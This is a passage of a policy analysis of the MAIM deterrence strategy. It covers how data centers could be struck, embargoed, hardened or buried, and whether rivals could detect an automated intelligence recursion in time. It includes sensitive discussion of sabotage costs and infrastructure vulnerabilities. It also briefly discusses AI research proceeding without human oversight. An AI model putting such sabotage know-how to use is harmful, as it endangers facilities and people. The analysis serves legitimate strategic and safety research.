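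The war also kept interrupting repairs. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain sites again on March 24, and another zone there went down in April, which took the whole region offline. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy equipment slower and more expensive to bring in. Both problems could easily recur in a conflict over AI, where a state could see its rival repairing a site and strike it again.

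Backup copies in a neighboring zone protected customers less than they had expected. A cloud region is divided into zones with separate data centers, so that one zone can take over if another has a fire or power failure. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so recovery plans that assumed only one zone would fail did not work. An AI developer should therefore store checkpoints well outside the region where it trains its models.

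Customers with copies elsewhere recovered quickly. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and said the next day that its services were back. Amazon said in a September statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, that most customers had resumed operations in other regions. These customers were delayed by a day, or perhaps a few weeks, while the sites themselves were down for more than seven months. This strongly supports Wildeford and Delaney, at least for work that fits in spare capacity elsewhere.

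A frontier training run would be harder to move. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that AI data centers tend to be far larger and much more expensive than the cloud sites that Iran hit. Each of Amazon's customers needed a small part of the company's worldwide network, but a developer that lost several hundred thousand linked chips would need a large part of another company's. Moving might also create a security problem. The Emirates usually requires domestic companies to keep their data in the country, but it allowed some organizations to send it abroad after the strikes. A government would be far more reluctant to let the weights of its most advanced model leave a secure site.

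An AI developer's downtime might also be shorter than Amazon's. Amazon could serve most of its customers from other regions, so it had less reason to hurry than a developer in a close race, and waiting until the attacks stopped may have been sensible. A great power could probably repair a site in its interior faster than Amazon could in a war zone with a blocked shipping route. The great power would still need to dry out, rewire and inspect a damaged building, and seven months is as long as the upper estimate of the American lead.

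The Gulf evidence on growth is mixed. EnterpriseAM found that construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects had generally continued, although insurance costs rose sharply and some deliveries were late. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the large Abu Dhabi campus it had agreed to join in 2025. The Emirates was considering a plan to spread that campus across the country, which could make it a less concentrated target.

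### An estimate of six months to a year

The most alarming published estimate for an AI site, from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), is that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year. Harris and Harris withheld the details from the public version. They also reported an attempted attack on another company's site that would have shut the whole facility for months if it had worked.

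Their evidence comes from conversations with officials and data center operators and from a visit to one site with former special forces personnel. Outsiders cannot check the redacted estimate, and the two men's firm advises the government on this kind of risk. Their range is still believable because the downtime in the Gulf has already passed its lower end.

The estimate leaves out the size of the loss. At Epoch AI's typical cost, $2 billion buys about 45 megawatts of server power, a twentieth of what Colossus 2 has. Losing a site that size for a year would barely affect a company with many larger ones. The estimate matters more if the same kind of attack works on a $35 billion campus, or on many smaller sites at once. Harris and Harris told Perrigo that the most advanced sites under construction were probably vulnerable too, but their downtime estimate is for the $2 billion site.

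Harris and Harris think China could lengthen the outage without attacking anything. Chinese factories make most or all of the world's supply of many data center components, including generators and transformers. If China believed that the United States was close to superintelligence, they would expect it to slow shipments of these parts without announcing it. An American developer might then have replacement chips but lack the equipment to run them.

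### Cutting off the supply

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. This answers the argument from growth, because a project can't outgrow its losses without new chips. But only a few states could block the supply, and each would do it in a different way.

American companies design the best AI chips, and many sales abroad need a license that the United States government can refuse. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) describes how this affects the United Arab Emirates, a friendly country. A rule that Washington published in July lets two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, buy advanced American chips without a license until April 6, 2027. After that, they must either become American companies, a term the rule does not define, or apply for a license.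 Chips from Nvidia's competitors AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals, so changing suppliers would not help.

That kind of control works less well against China, because China makes its own AI chips. Every site Epoch AI names as a record holder since August 2024 is American, so China does not seem to have matched the largest clusters. This is only weak evidence about its total chip production, because it could spread the chips over many smaller sites. A block on foreign chips would probably delay Chinese developers, but American licensing could not stop them altogether. To go further, the United States would have to interfere with the machines and materials that Chinese chip factories import, or sabotage the factories themselves.

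China's greatest leverage is over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. A blockade or invasion could stop deliveries to American developers for as long as it lasted, and damage to the factories would take years to repair. Either step belongs near the top of Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder, with broader hostilities, because it would damage the entire world economy and could draw the United States into a war. A threat that would do this much harm to the state making it is hard to believe, except perhaps when that state thinks its survival is at stake.

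It also would not immediately give China the lead. American developers would keep the chips they had, and China would lose any Taiwanese supply of its own. From then on, the balance would depend on how many chips China could make at home. If China had a quarter of the American total and could double its stock every year while the American stock stood still, it would need two years to catch up. That is slow compared with a strike, but the American project would still fall behind its planned schedule.

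Withholding electrical equipment is much less dangerous for China, because it can blame the delay on high demand. The effect would probably be modest at first, because American companies could divert equipment in transit and on building sites to repairs. They could also pay other manufacturers to expand. Like covert tampering, an undeclared slowdown would do little to deter a rival that mistook it for an ordinary shortage.

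Timing limits every kind of embargo. Blocking new supply doesn't affect chips that are already installed, so it would stop a state from rebuilding a destroyed data center but not from moving the project to other data centers. With around 15 million H100-equivalents in the country, the American government could replace a site the size of Colossus 2 without importing anything, if it was willing to take 7% of the chips from other users. An embargo would hurt a project that needed far more compute than it had much more than one that was weeks from finishing. A state that wanted to use an embargo against a rival's bid for superintelligence would therefore have to begin many months ahead, when it would be least sure that the bid was real. A rival that saw the embargo coming could also stockpile chips.

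Most other states have no such leverage. Taiwan could refuse to sell chips, but it depends on American protection. Russia has neither a strong AI program nor control over an essential part of the chip supply. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in that position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

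## Buried, hardened and defended data centers

A developer that would need months to recover from an attack has good reason to protect its data centers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that this way out of MAIM is impractical. They wrote that nobody can currently defend a data center on the surface against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course. Burying the data center would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The buried chips would also be hard to cool, the site would be even harder to expand, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

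### Cost and construction time

In March 2025, several hundred billion dollars was far more than any AI developer spent in a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together now spend that much annually, mostly on data centers and equipment. Epoch AI's data suggest a similar scale. The world seems to have added 4.5 million H100-equivalents in about three months of early 2026, which would have cost nearly $150 billion to install at Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent.

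The $300 billion figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the site. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computing hardware, which would cost the same underground. If burial made everything else three to five times as expensive, a buried gigawatt would cost between $72 billion and $100 billion. At that price, $300 billion would pay for three or four gigawatts, compared with nearly seven on the surface.

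This supports the argument that protection makes a developer less competitive. A developer that buried all its data centers would have between 44% and 61% as much compute as a rival that spent the same budget on the surface. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the developer would be roughly six to eleven months behind, which is longer than most recent estimates of the American lead. The gap would be smaller if a shortage of chips or electricity, rather than money, already limited both developers.

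Construction time is a more serious obstacle. Colossus 2 took 15 and a half months to reach 946 megawatts, so a buried equivalent would take about four to six and a half years. The developer could keep working at surface sites in the meantime, but the bunker would not protect that work until it opened. The bunker might also be too small by the time it opened. If the power needs of the leading sites keep doubling every year, a site designed to match today's largest will have about a sixteenth of the leaders' power after four years.

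Expanding a buried site is difficult for the same reason. Performance is growing 2.5-fold a year while power use doubles, so each unit of power supplies only about a quarter more computing each year. A buried site that only installed newer chips would therefore fall further behind every year, and its owners would have to keep digging to keep up.

Using an existing mine or bunker can save much of the digging, and companies already run data centers in some. One of the largest, Lefdal Mine in Norway, occupies a former olivine mine and has room for roughly 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the power of Colossus 2. No well-known underground data center comes close to a gigawatt.

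### Sabotage during construction

A long construction period gives saboteurs more time, but it also gives engineers longer to inspect the parts they receive. Harris and Harris write that an adversary could compromise many of the Chinese-made components in American data centers. Burial does not protect against a faulty part that the builders install.

An attack on a half-built bunker would also destroy less than an attack on a working data center, because the chips, which are the most expensive part, usually go in near the end. The developer's other sites would keep running, and it would mainly lose the protection the bunker was meant to provide. That might be enough for a rival that wants only to keep the project exposed. The rival could attack again whenever building resumed, but each attack would risk war long before the project posed much danger.

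### Getting the heat out

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a gigawatt data center has to get rid of nearly a gigawatt of heat for as long as it runs. Burying the data center removes the easiest place to put that heat, the surrounding air.

The rock around a buried data center cannot absorb its heat for long. About one day's heat from a gigawatt site would warm two million cubic meters of rock by 20°C, and heat spreads through rock slowly. The site therefore has to carry the heat to the surface or into a large body of water. The table gives rough requirements for removing a gigawatt of heat, calculated from how much heat water and air can hold.

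| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Evaporating water in cooling towers | About 36,000 tonnes of water a day |
| Warming river or sea water by 10°C | About 24 cubic meters of water a second |
| Blowing air past radiators and warming it by 15°C | About 55,000 cubic meters of air a second |

Surface data centers have the same cooling requirements, so these don't rule out a buried site. Lefdal Mine uses cold fjord water, and a gigawatt site could use water from the sea or a large river. But towers, fans, pumps or water intakes have to stay outside the protected space. Power also depends on the outside, because lines and substations bring it in, and generators at the site need fuel, air and somewhere to send their exhaust.

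Burial therefore does much more to protect the chips than to keep them running. An attacker could leave most of the computing equipment intact and still put the site out of action for months, as happened at Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

The developer would still keep about two thirds of the site's value, could move the chips elsewhere, and could store spare cooling and electrical equipment underground to speed up repairs. An underground reservoir could also cover a short interruption in cooling, but not a long one. If the water could warm by 20°C, absorbing an hour's heat would take about 43,000 cubic meters, or some 17 Olympic swimming pools, and absorbing a day's heat would take about a million cubic meters.

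### How much protection is enough

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a sufficiently motivated military project could put its data centers underground or in other defensible positions. A commercial developer has to justify the expense to investors, but a government that thought its survival depended on superintelligence might pay much more. It might also bury only part of the project.

Suppose a rival has a 90% chance of disabling a project's main site on the surface and a 30% chance of disabling a buried reserve, with independent outcomes. Its chance of disabling both is 27%, far below the 89% needed for denial alone to deter a state in the earlier example about whether to race. If the reserve held a fifth of the compute, a run two weeks from completion could finish there in ten weeks, a delay of eight weeks, which is much shorter than a four-month lead. A run with a year of work left would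 need five years on the reserve, so a bunker of this size mainly protects projects that are almost finished.

MIRI's Abecassis argues that denial has to make the rival project's failure almost certain. If that's right, the defender doesn't need an invulnerable site. Wildeford and Delaney apply the same idea to the attacker, who may decide against a strike that seems too unlikely to work.

Defenses can prevent a missile strike even if they wouldn't reliably stop one. Suppose the attacker values stopping the project at 100 units and expects a strike to bring it 60 units of harm, including from retaliation, whether or not the strike works. The strike is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. A defender that reduces this chance from 90% to 50% has therefore prevented the strike.

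The result depends heavily on how much the attacker fears the project. If stopping it is worth 1,000 to the attacker, the threshold falls to 6%, and moderate protection makes no difference. If the attacker uses covert tampering that costs it only 5, the threshold is 5% even at the lower stakes. Partial hardening should therefore discourage missile strikes more than tampering, and work best against rivals who don't think their survival is at stake, whereas MAIM assumes that rivals do think so.

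### Partial measures

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that closing all the main weaknesses in the near term would be expensive. But a developer could choose to close only some of them, and most ways to do so are much easier than burying a data center.

| Measure | Main threat it reduces | Main cost | Can a rival see it from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defense | Drones and some missiles | Interceptors that armed forces need elsewhere | Usually |
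| Spare power and cooling plant | Long outages | Equipment that is already scarce | In part |
| Distance between buildings | One strike disabling the whole site | Land and cables | Yes |
| Staff vetting and restricted access | Insiders, theft and tampering | Slower hiring and research | Hardly |
| Isolated networks and closer monitoring | Cyberattack | Slower research | Hardly |
| Burial | Physical damage to the chips | Time, money and cooling | Yes, if the site is new and large |

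The claim that data centers "cannot be defended" against hypersonic missiles is too strong if it means that every missile would get through. In May 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that Ukraine had used an American Patriot system to shoot down a Kinzhal, a Russian missile that Moscow calls hypersonic. However, the Kinzhal is less maneuverable than some newer weapons, and a single interception is poor evidence of how a defense would do against a barrage.

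Air defense could be useful even if it often failed. If it stopped 70% of incoming missiles, an attacker would need more than three times as many to do the same damage. Across ten or twenty large sites, that could exhaust the attacker's stock of its best missiles. A larger barrage would also be harder to present as a limited act, and the defender might mistake it for the start of a general war, which makes a strike more dangerous for both sides.

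Spare equipment would have helped in the Gulf. Duplicating everything except the computing hardware would add about a third to the cost of a typical site, and often less, since many sites already have some backup. Supply may be a tighter constraint than cost, because the back orders that slow repairs would also delay the purchase of spares.

Vetting staff and isolating networks cost less, but they slow down research and do not protect against missiles. If they prevented all theft and tampering, a rival would have to either accept the project or bomb it, so blocking covert sabotage can leave only more violent ways to stop a project.

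### Hardening as provocation

Proponents also reply that, even if hardening were cheap, a rival might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack before it was complete. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation". The commenter who defended MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay could imagine states treating efforts to harden, disperse and conceal AI projects as an act of war if AI became important enough to them, but conceded that this would reverse current attitudes.

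The slow pace of burial makes the danger worse in one respect, because a state that sees a rival digging for four years or more knows roughly when it will lose the chance to attack. Leaders who fear the finished site have a motive to act before then. But this is also when they know least about what the site will do, since they can learn little from a half-built cavern about the models that might run in it, and superintelligence may still look distant.

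Iran's Fordow plant, which enriches uranium inside a mountain, is a precedent for hardened data centers. When the United States, Britain and France exposed it in 2009, President Obama said that its size and configuration did not fit a peaceful program. No state bombed it until June 2025, when the United States used bombs built for deep targets, and governments and experts disagreed about how much damage they had done. Burial raised suspicion, but it also limited the number of states that could attack the plant and left the result of the strike in doubt. The case fits both the proponents' fear that hardening is provocative and the critics' belief that it is worthwhile.

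Fordow was also secret at first, but hardening and secrecy are separate choices. A state can harden a site and still let inspectors in, or leave a site exposed and hide what it computes there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry more about hiding than hardening. They describe a state that starts concealing its most advanced work, which leads its rival to conclude wrongly that a particular data center is training the most capable system yet and to consider firing missiles at it.

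This separation weakens the proponents' reply but does not defeat it. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation", which leaves room for modest protection. They find a hardened project most alarming when its owners also refuse to negotiate. Wildeford and Delaney's alternative to MAIM has those features. The United States would harden its projects, make it difficult for rivals to judge their progress, and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. Wildeford and Delaney themselves call this strategy risky.

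Mazarr expects protection to calm the rivalry, but his list of measures also includes concealing parts of the AI infrastructure. Concealment is hard to reconcile with his wish for the two states to reassure each other and know more about each other's progress. His case would be stronger if they hardened their infrastructure openly.

### The comparison with missile defense

Hardening could protect one state but alarm its rival, so the proponents suggest that states agree not to do it. They cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended areas each, with at most 100 interceptors per area. In 1974 the two countries cut this to one area each. A country that could block most incoming missiles might think it could attack first and survive the retaliation. Limiting defenses kept both sides vulnerable, which gave each less reason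 to attack or to build ever more missiles.

Nuclear strategy also contains an argument for the opposite policy. Both superpowers put their missiles in hardened silos, which the treaty did not prohibit. A country with protected missiles was more confident that it could retaliate after an attack, so it had less need to fire early in a crisis. Unlike a missile shield over cities, a hardened silo did not threaten the rival's ability to retaliate.

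The dispute over data centers is largely about whether a protected one is more like a missile shield or a missile silo. If superintelligence would let its owner overcome every rival, protecting the project that builds it is like building a shield, because it secures a path to an attack that nobody could answer. Hendrycks and Khoja hold this view. If advanced AI arrives gradually and gives only limited advantages, a protected data center is more like a silo, because its owner does not have to act before a rival destroys its program. Mazarr holds this view and explicitly compares resilience to a secure ability to retaliate.

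Frelinger and Mueller take a position close to Mazarr's, but their AGI Rideout strategy would also develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. This partly addresses the fear of a shield, because a state that could withstand its rival's AI-enabled weapons would have less reason to attack the data centers that produced them. MAIM's supporters, however, want to reduce both the danger of war and the danger of losing control of an AI system. The strategy could reduce the first but would leave the second unchanged, because it would not slow AI progress.

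### Whether anyone could verify a ban

Large buried sites should be fairly easy to police because they take years to dig and must release a gigawatt of heat. Rivals can check each other's big construction projects without inspectors on the ground. In 1983, American intelligence found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one.

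The same case shows how slowly a dispute can move, since the Soviet government denied the violation for six years, until 1989. That would be far too long in a race where the lead is a few months, although a large bunker might take almost as long to build. The United States left the treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. A state that left a ban on buried data centers could not finish a new bunker in six months, so its rivals would have some years to respond.

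Existing mines, tunnels and bunkers would shorten that warning. A state could also dig caverns for storage or military use, then move chips in after leaving the agreement. A useful ban would therefore have to cover suitable underground space as well as data centers, or the chips would have to be tracked. The inspections and chip-location checks that MAIM's proponents recommend would help, but inspectors who can see a site's layout, power supply and security would also learn how to attack it.

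Most of the partial measures are harder for an agreement to cover. Outsiders can count air-defense batteries and measure the distance between buildings, but companies have ordinary reasons to install backup generators and spread out a campus. Staff vetting and network security are almost invisible from outside. An agreement could probably limit burial and heavy air defense and leave the rest to each state.

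Barnett and Scher ask instead how to expose AI development "to sabotage by the right actors". One possibility they raise is a workable version of putting bombs under each other's data centers. Such a device would let a rival shut down a project even at an otherwise well-protected site. Both states would have to trust that it worked, that the host could not remove it, and that nobody else could set it off. They pose this as a research question and do not claim to have a design.

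### Protection against thieves and criminals

The phrase "the right actors" points to a conflict within the proponents' strategy. The proponents also want to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands, which requires strong protection for model weights. Many people outside the MAIM debate want that protection too. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a research organization in Washington, recommends that American defense and intelligence agencies work with other federal bodies to set guidelines for protecting weights from theft and test them in a government facility.

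A network that a rival's intelligence service can enter is easier for others to enter too. In theory, a developer could stop criminals while remaining vulnerable to the most capable states. Delaney's point about stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity relies on this gap in ability between criminals and states. AI tools may be closing that gap by giving less skilled attackers some of the abilities that only states used to have. A developer cannot choose a level of security that lets in China and reliably keeps out everyone else, and few companies would accept the liability for trying.

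Leaving a data center exposed to missiles makes it vulnerable mainly to states, because few other groups have weapons that can reach a well-guarded site deep inside a great power. A ban on deep burial would conflict very little with ordinary security, because developers could still encrypt weights, vet staff and isolate their networks.

Cheap physical attacks are an exception. A criminal or terrorist group could afford the $20,000 attack that Harris and Harris describe. Any agreement would have to let states defend against small drones and intruders while limiting missile defenses, and some radars would serve both purposes.

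An agreement drawn this way would still change MAIM, because securing networks against thieves would also make covert sabotage harder. States would remain vulnerable mainly to missiles, which are near the top of the escalation ladder and which MAIM's proponents hope nobody will ever have to use.

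## Seeing a dangerous project in time to stop it

A threat of sabotage deters a state by making it expect to lose more from a forbidden project than from a permitted one, so the attacker has to be able to tell them apart. Suppose an attack does 50 units of damage. If a rival strikes 90% of forbidden projects and mistakenly strikes 10% of permitted ones, a state expects to lose 45 units by pursuing a forbidden project and 5 by pursuing a permitted one. The difference of 40 units is the deterrent. If the rival can't tell the projects apart and strikes half of each kind, the state expects to lose 25 units either way and has no reason to hold back, however much damage each attack does.

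The rival also has to find out about a project early enough to stop it from succeeding.

### The activity that would cross the line

The proposal's main red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with an AI system that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human speed. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which together design the next generation of AI. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

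Crossing this line may not require any new buildings. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many automated researchers one company could already run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and in one set of tests AI models used about half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily tokens could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones.

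A company that started a recursion this way would have to take the capacity from its customers. Outsiders might notice higher prices or tighter usage limits, but an ordinary chip shortage has the same effects.

### What a rival can observe

In an AI Frontiers commentary, Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM's proponents rely too heavily on chips, computing capacity and data centers to judge a rival's progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much, and none of them appears in a satellite image. American analysts who watched only hardware, for example, might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that let China pull ahead with the chips it already had.

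Arnold's example of a missed advance is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model shocked financial markets in January 2025. DeepSeek had built R1 with much less money and infrastructure than American companies needed for their leading models. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The publication inferred that American intelligence agencies had not given adequate warning.

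DeepSeek's publications explain part of the surprise. Its report on V3, the model on which it built R1, put the final training run at about $5.6 million on 2,048 Nvidia chips. An analyst looking for unusually large data centers would have had no reason to single out a cluster that small, which supports Arnold's argument. But DeepSeek published that report in December 2024, weeks before the shock, and had released a preview of R1 in November. The $5.6 million also excluded earlier research and experiments, so the real cost difference was smaller than many people assumed. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had come out first.

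Officials had therefore underestimated a company that was catching up in public. The case is weaker evidence that a state could take the lead in secret, but a state hiding its progress would not publish technical reports, so its rivals would have even less information.

Progress can also come in bursts. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, compares two Anthropic models released two months apart in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Reading Anthropic's chart by eye, it estimates that a composite score of AI ability rose by about 8 points between them, a gain that had previously taken about six months. A rival that extrapolated from the earlier model would have underestimated the later one by several months of progress. Although this is a rough estimate of a single jump, a monitoring system has to cope with such jumps.

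Arnold also counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, and several more in allied European countries, some with many sites. He thinks China can spy on its rivals more easily because security at Western companies is poor, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that can monitor its citizens more freely. American analysts have one advantage because leading Chinese companies often release their models for anyone to download and examine. The number of laboratories probably overstates the problem, because few have enough compute to run a recursion that would worry a great power. Watchers could concentrate on those few, at least until decentralized training lets smaller sites combine their work.

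Spies could supply much of what satellite images leave out. But an agent who learns enough to judge a rival's progress can also copy the rival's methods, and the rival cannot tell which the agent came to do. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying, but Arnold notes that botched missions nearly caused dangerous escalation. A state that fears sabotage also has a motive to plant false information that makes its project look less advanced.

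Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race for superintelligence. That fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger. It does less to support the claim that MAIM deters, because a state has little to fear from rivals who can't see what it is doing.

### How much time a rival would have

Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months and thinks rivals could detect and disrupt it. Abecassis quotes him and answers that others find it plausible that a recursion could move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja give the timescale in this objection as days to weeks and reply that most projections are months to years, but they don't name those projections. Arnold mentions an even faster possibility, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff" over minutes, hours or days.

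The time available to stop a project is the length of the recursion minus the time a rival needs to detect it, decide what to do and attack. Chan and colleagues model that length, starting from an estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. If returns to research stayed at their historical level, each doubling after full automation would take about 76% as long as the one before, and progress would reach ten times its starting pace after about 17 months.

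Suppose a rival needs four months to detect the recursion, two to decide and one to attack. The attack then comes in month seven, with ten months to spare. Most of the uncertainty is in the detection time, because the early months of the recursion look much like ordinary progress. The table, calculated from the same model, shows how late the acceleration comes. The last column gives the leader's gain over a rival that continues at the starting pace.

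| Months since full automation | Pace of progress compared with the start | Lead gained, in months of progress at the starting pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 times | Less than 1 |
| 8 | 1.7 times | 2 |
| 12 | 2.7 times | 7 |
| 16 | 6 times | 19 |

By month seven the leader has gained less than two months. If detection takes a year instead, the attack comes in month 15 with two months to spare, but the leader has gained about 15 months, more than twice the upper estimate of the current American lead. Disabling the project for a few months would then still leave the rival far behind. If the recursion took only three weeks, a rival would have no margin even if it completed each of the three steps in a week.

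A recursion that takes days or weeks would be hard to achieve with the way developers build models now. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. To go much faster, a project would have to keep improving one model after its main training or find far more efficient ways to train. The researchers are unsure how much either approach could achieve.

Their 17-month figure is also uncertain. The model ignores shortages of chips and data, which could slow the process. It also relies on past estimates of how much extra research effort speeds up progress in three areas of AI. For two of those areas, the plausible range includes values at which progress would fade after full automation. In that case, a recursion could begin without producing a runaway lead, and a rival that attacked at the first sign of it would have started a conflict for little reason.

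States could respond faster by agreeing in advance what they would do, which is one purpose of the escalation ladder. But advance planning does little to help with detection, the weakest part of the example.

### How visible research automation was in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research its AI model, Claude, was doing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale Anthropic used, devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working without people. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, and it did not work fully autonomously in any of the work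 Anthropic measured.

OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 model still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

These reports support the proponents' expectation that the approach will be gradual, taking at least months. But outsiders have them only because the companies chose to publish them. Anthropic compiled its index from internal work records, including staff messages, and its *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the laboratories hold the most informative evidence, such as how many experiments AI agents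 run and how those experiments fail. A spy who could read a company's messages might be able to make a similar estimate.

Companies may also stop releasing their best systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use. Their main reasons were that releasing such models would help competitors and that serving customers uses scarce chips. Others thought the need for revenue would force companies to release them, or that employees would leak the news.

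Even people with good access disagree about how much faster research has become. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already mastered most of the relevant tests. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic thought AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed.

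Part of the difficulty is that research needs chips as well as people, so making staff more productive speeds up overall progress by a smaller amount. One guess, in a METR note (2026), is that progress would double once researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around five. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40. A foreign intelligence service would have to answer the same question with less information.

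### A line that a developer can approach in small steps

A gradual rise gives rivals more time to respond but makes it harder to say when they should. Abecassis compares the problem to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances by steps too small for any one to justify a response. Claude's share of research leadership at Anthropic went from under 1% to 26% in six months, and no single month would have given another country an obvious reason to attack. Drawing the line at 60% rather than 50% would be equally hard to justify.

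The number of AI agents a project runs doesn't show whether it has crossed the line. In August, according to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. That is three times as many as in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration, but Anthropic's agents are far less capable than the imagined ones, and people still direct them. Whether a project crosses the line depends on how much people contribute, which is what outsiders are least able to judge. A developer could stay within the limit by keeping a person formally in charge of thousands of decisions that nobody has time to understand.

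One forecaster told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. A benchmark score is easy to check, but exceeding it might be harmless, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better but is difficult to measure. Another interviewee thought a line drawn too early could block useful work, and one drawn too late would be useless. The researchers interviewed were split on red lines, but almost all favored more transparency. They were not a random sample, because Field and colleagues chose many of the 182 people they invited through professional contacts. The interviews also took place before the rapid automation of 2026.

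Abecassis considers drawing the line at the ability to carry out a recursion, before anyone starts one. He doubts this would work, because AI companies improve their models broadly. A model trained to be excellent at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so the line would catch ordinary commercial products. Later improvements could also move a model past the line after its developers had tested it.

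Hendrycks and Khoja think that ambiguous red lines can deter. They compare them to laws that use words like "reasonable" and still influence how people behave. They consider tax law, which avoids such words, particularly fragile. They accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not work, and they expect states to begin with ambiguous lines and clarify them through continuing talks.

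Ambiguity is less of a problem when everyone can see the act itself. If a cyberattack blacked out American cities, the only doubt would be how the United States would respond. If a state suspected a recursion, it would also doubt whether one had happened. A court deciding what was reasonable can first examine evidence from both sides, but a state that suspects a recursion may have only its own spies' reports.

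The escalation ladder deals better with a project that advances in small steps. A rival could increase pressure as automation grew, starting with a private protest and moving on to minor sabotage, without having to pick a single moment that justified a missile strike. Early measures would do little harm if the suspicion turned out to be wrong. As with covert tampering, the target would have to know what had provoked the pressure, and the rival would have to ease it when the target changed course.

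### Threats and inspections

Inspectors inside a rival's laboratories could answer many of these questions. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of a maiming attack gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on spying alone. Abecassis objects that this is circular. A threat is credible only if the state making it can tell whether the rival has crossed the line, which it cannot do without the inspections it hopes to obtain by making the threat.

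He sees one way out, which is to threaten things with no clear link to dangerous AI, such as other AI projects or unrelated assets, until the rival opens its laboratories. States have good reason to resist such blackmail, and he warns that coerced information would need very careful checking.

The objection is strongest if a state must have reliable knowledge before it can make any threat. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a more gradual process, in which deterrence begins with each state's own spying and sabotage and develops into international verification. Rough intelligence might be enough to support a limited threat, and a state that is not running a recursion would have a reason to prove that it isn't. A rival could also threaten to act if the state refuses inspections, since a refusal is easy to observe.

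An honest state may refuse inspections to protect military or commercial secrets. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years, and the United States and its allies treated this as evidence of guilt when they invaded in 2003. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Threatening states that refuse inspections therefore works best when an honest state has little to lose by letting inspectors in.

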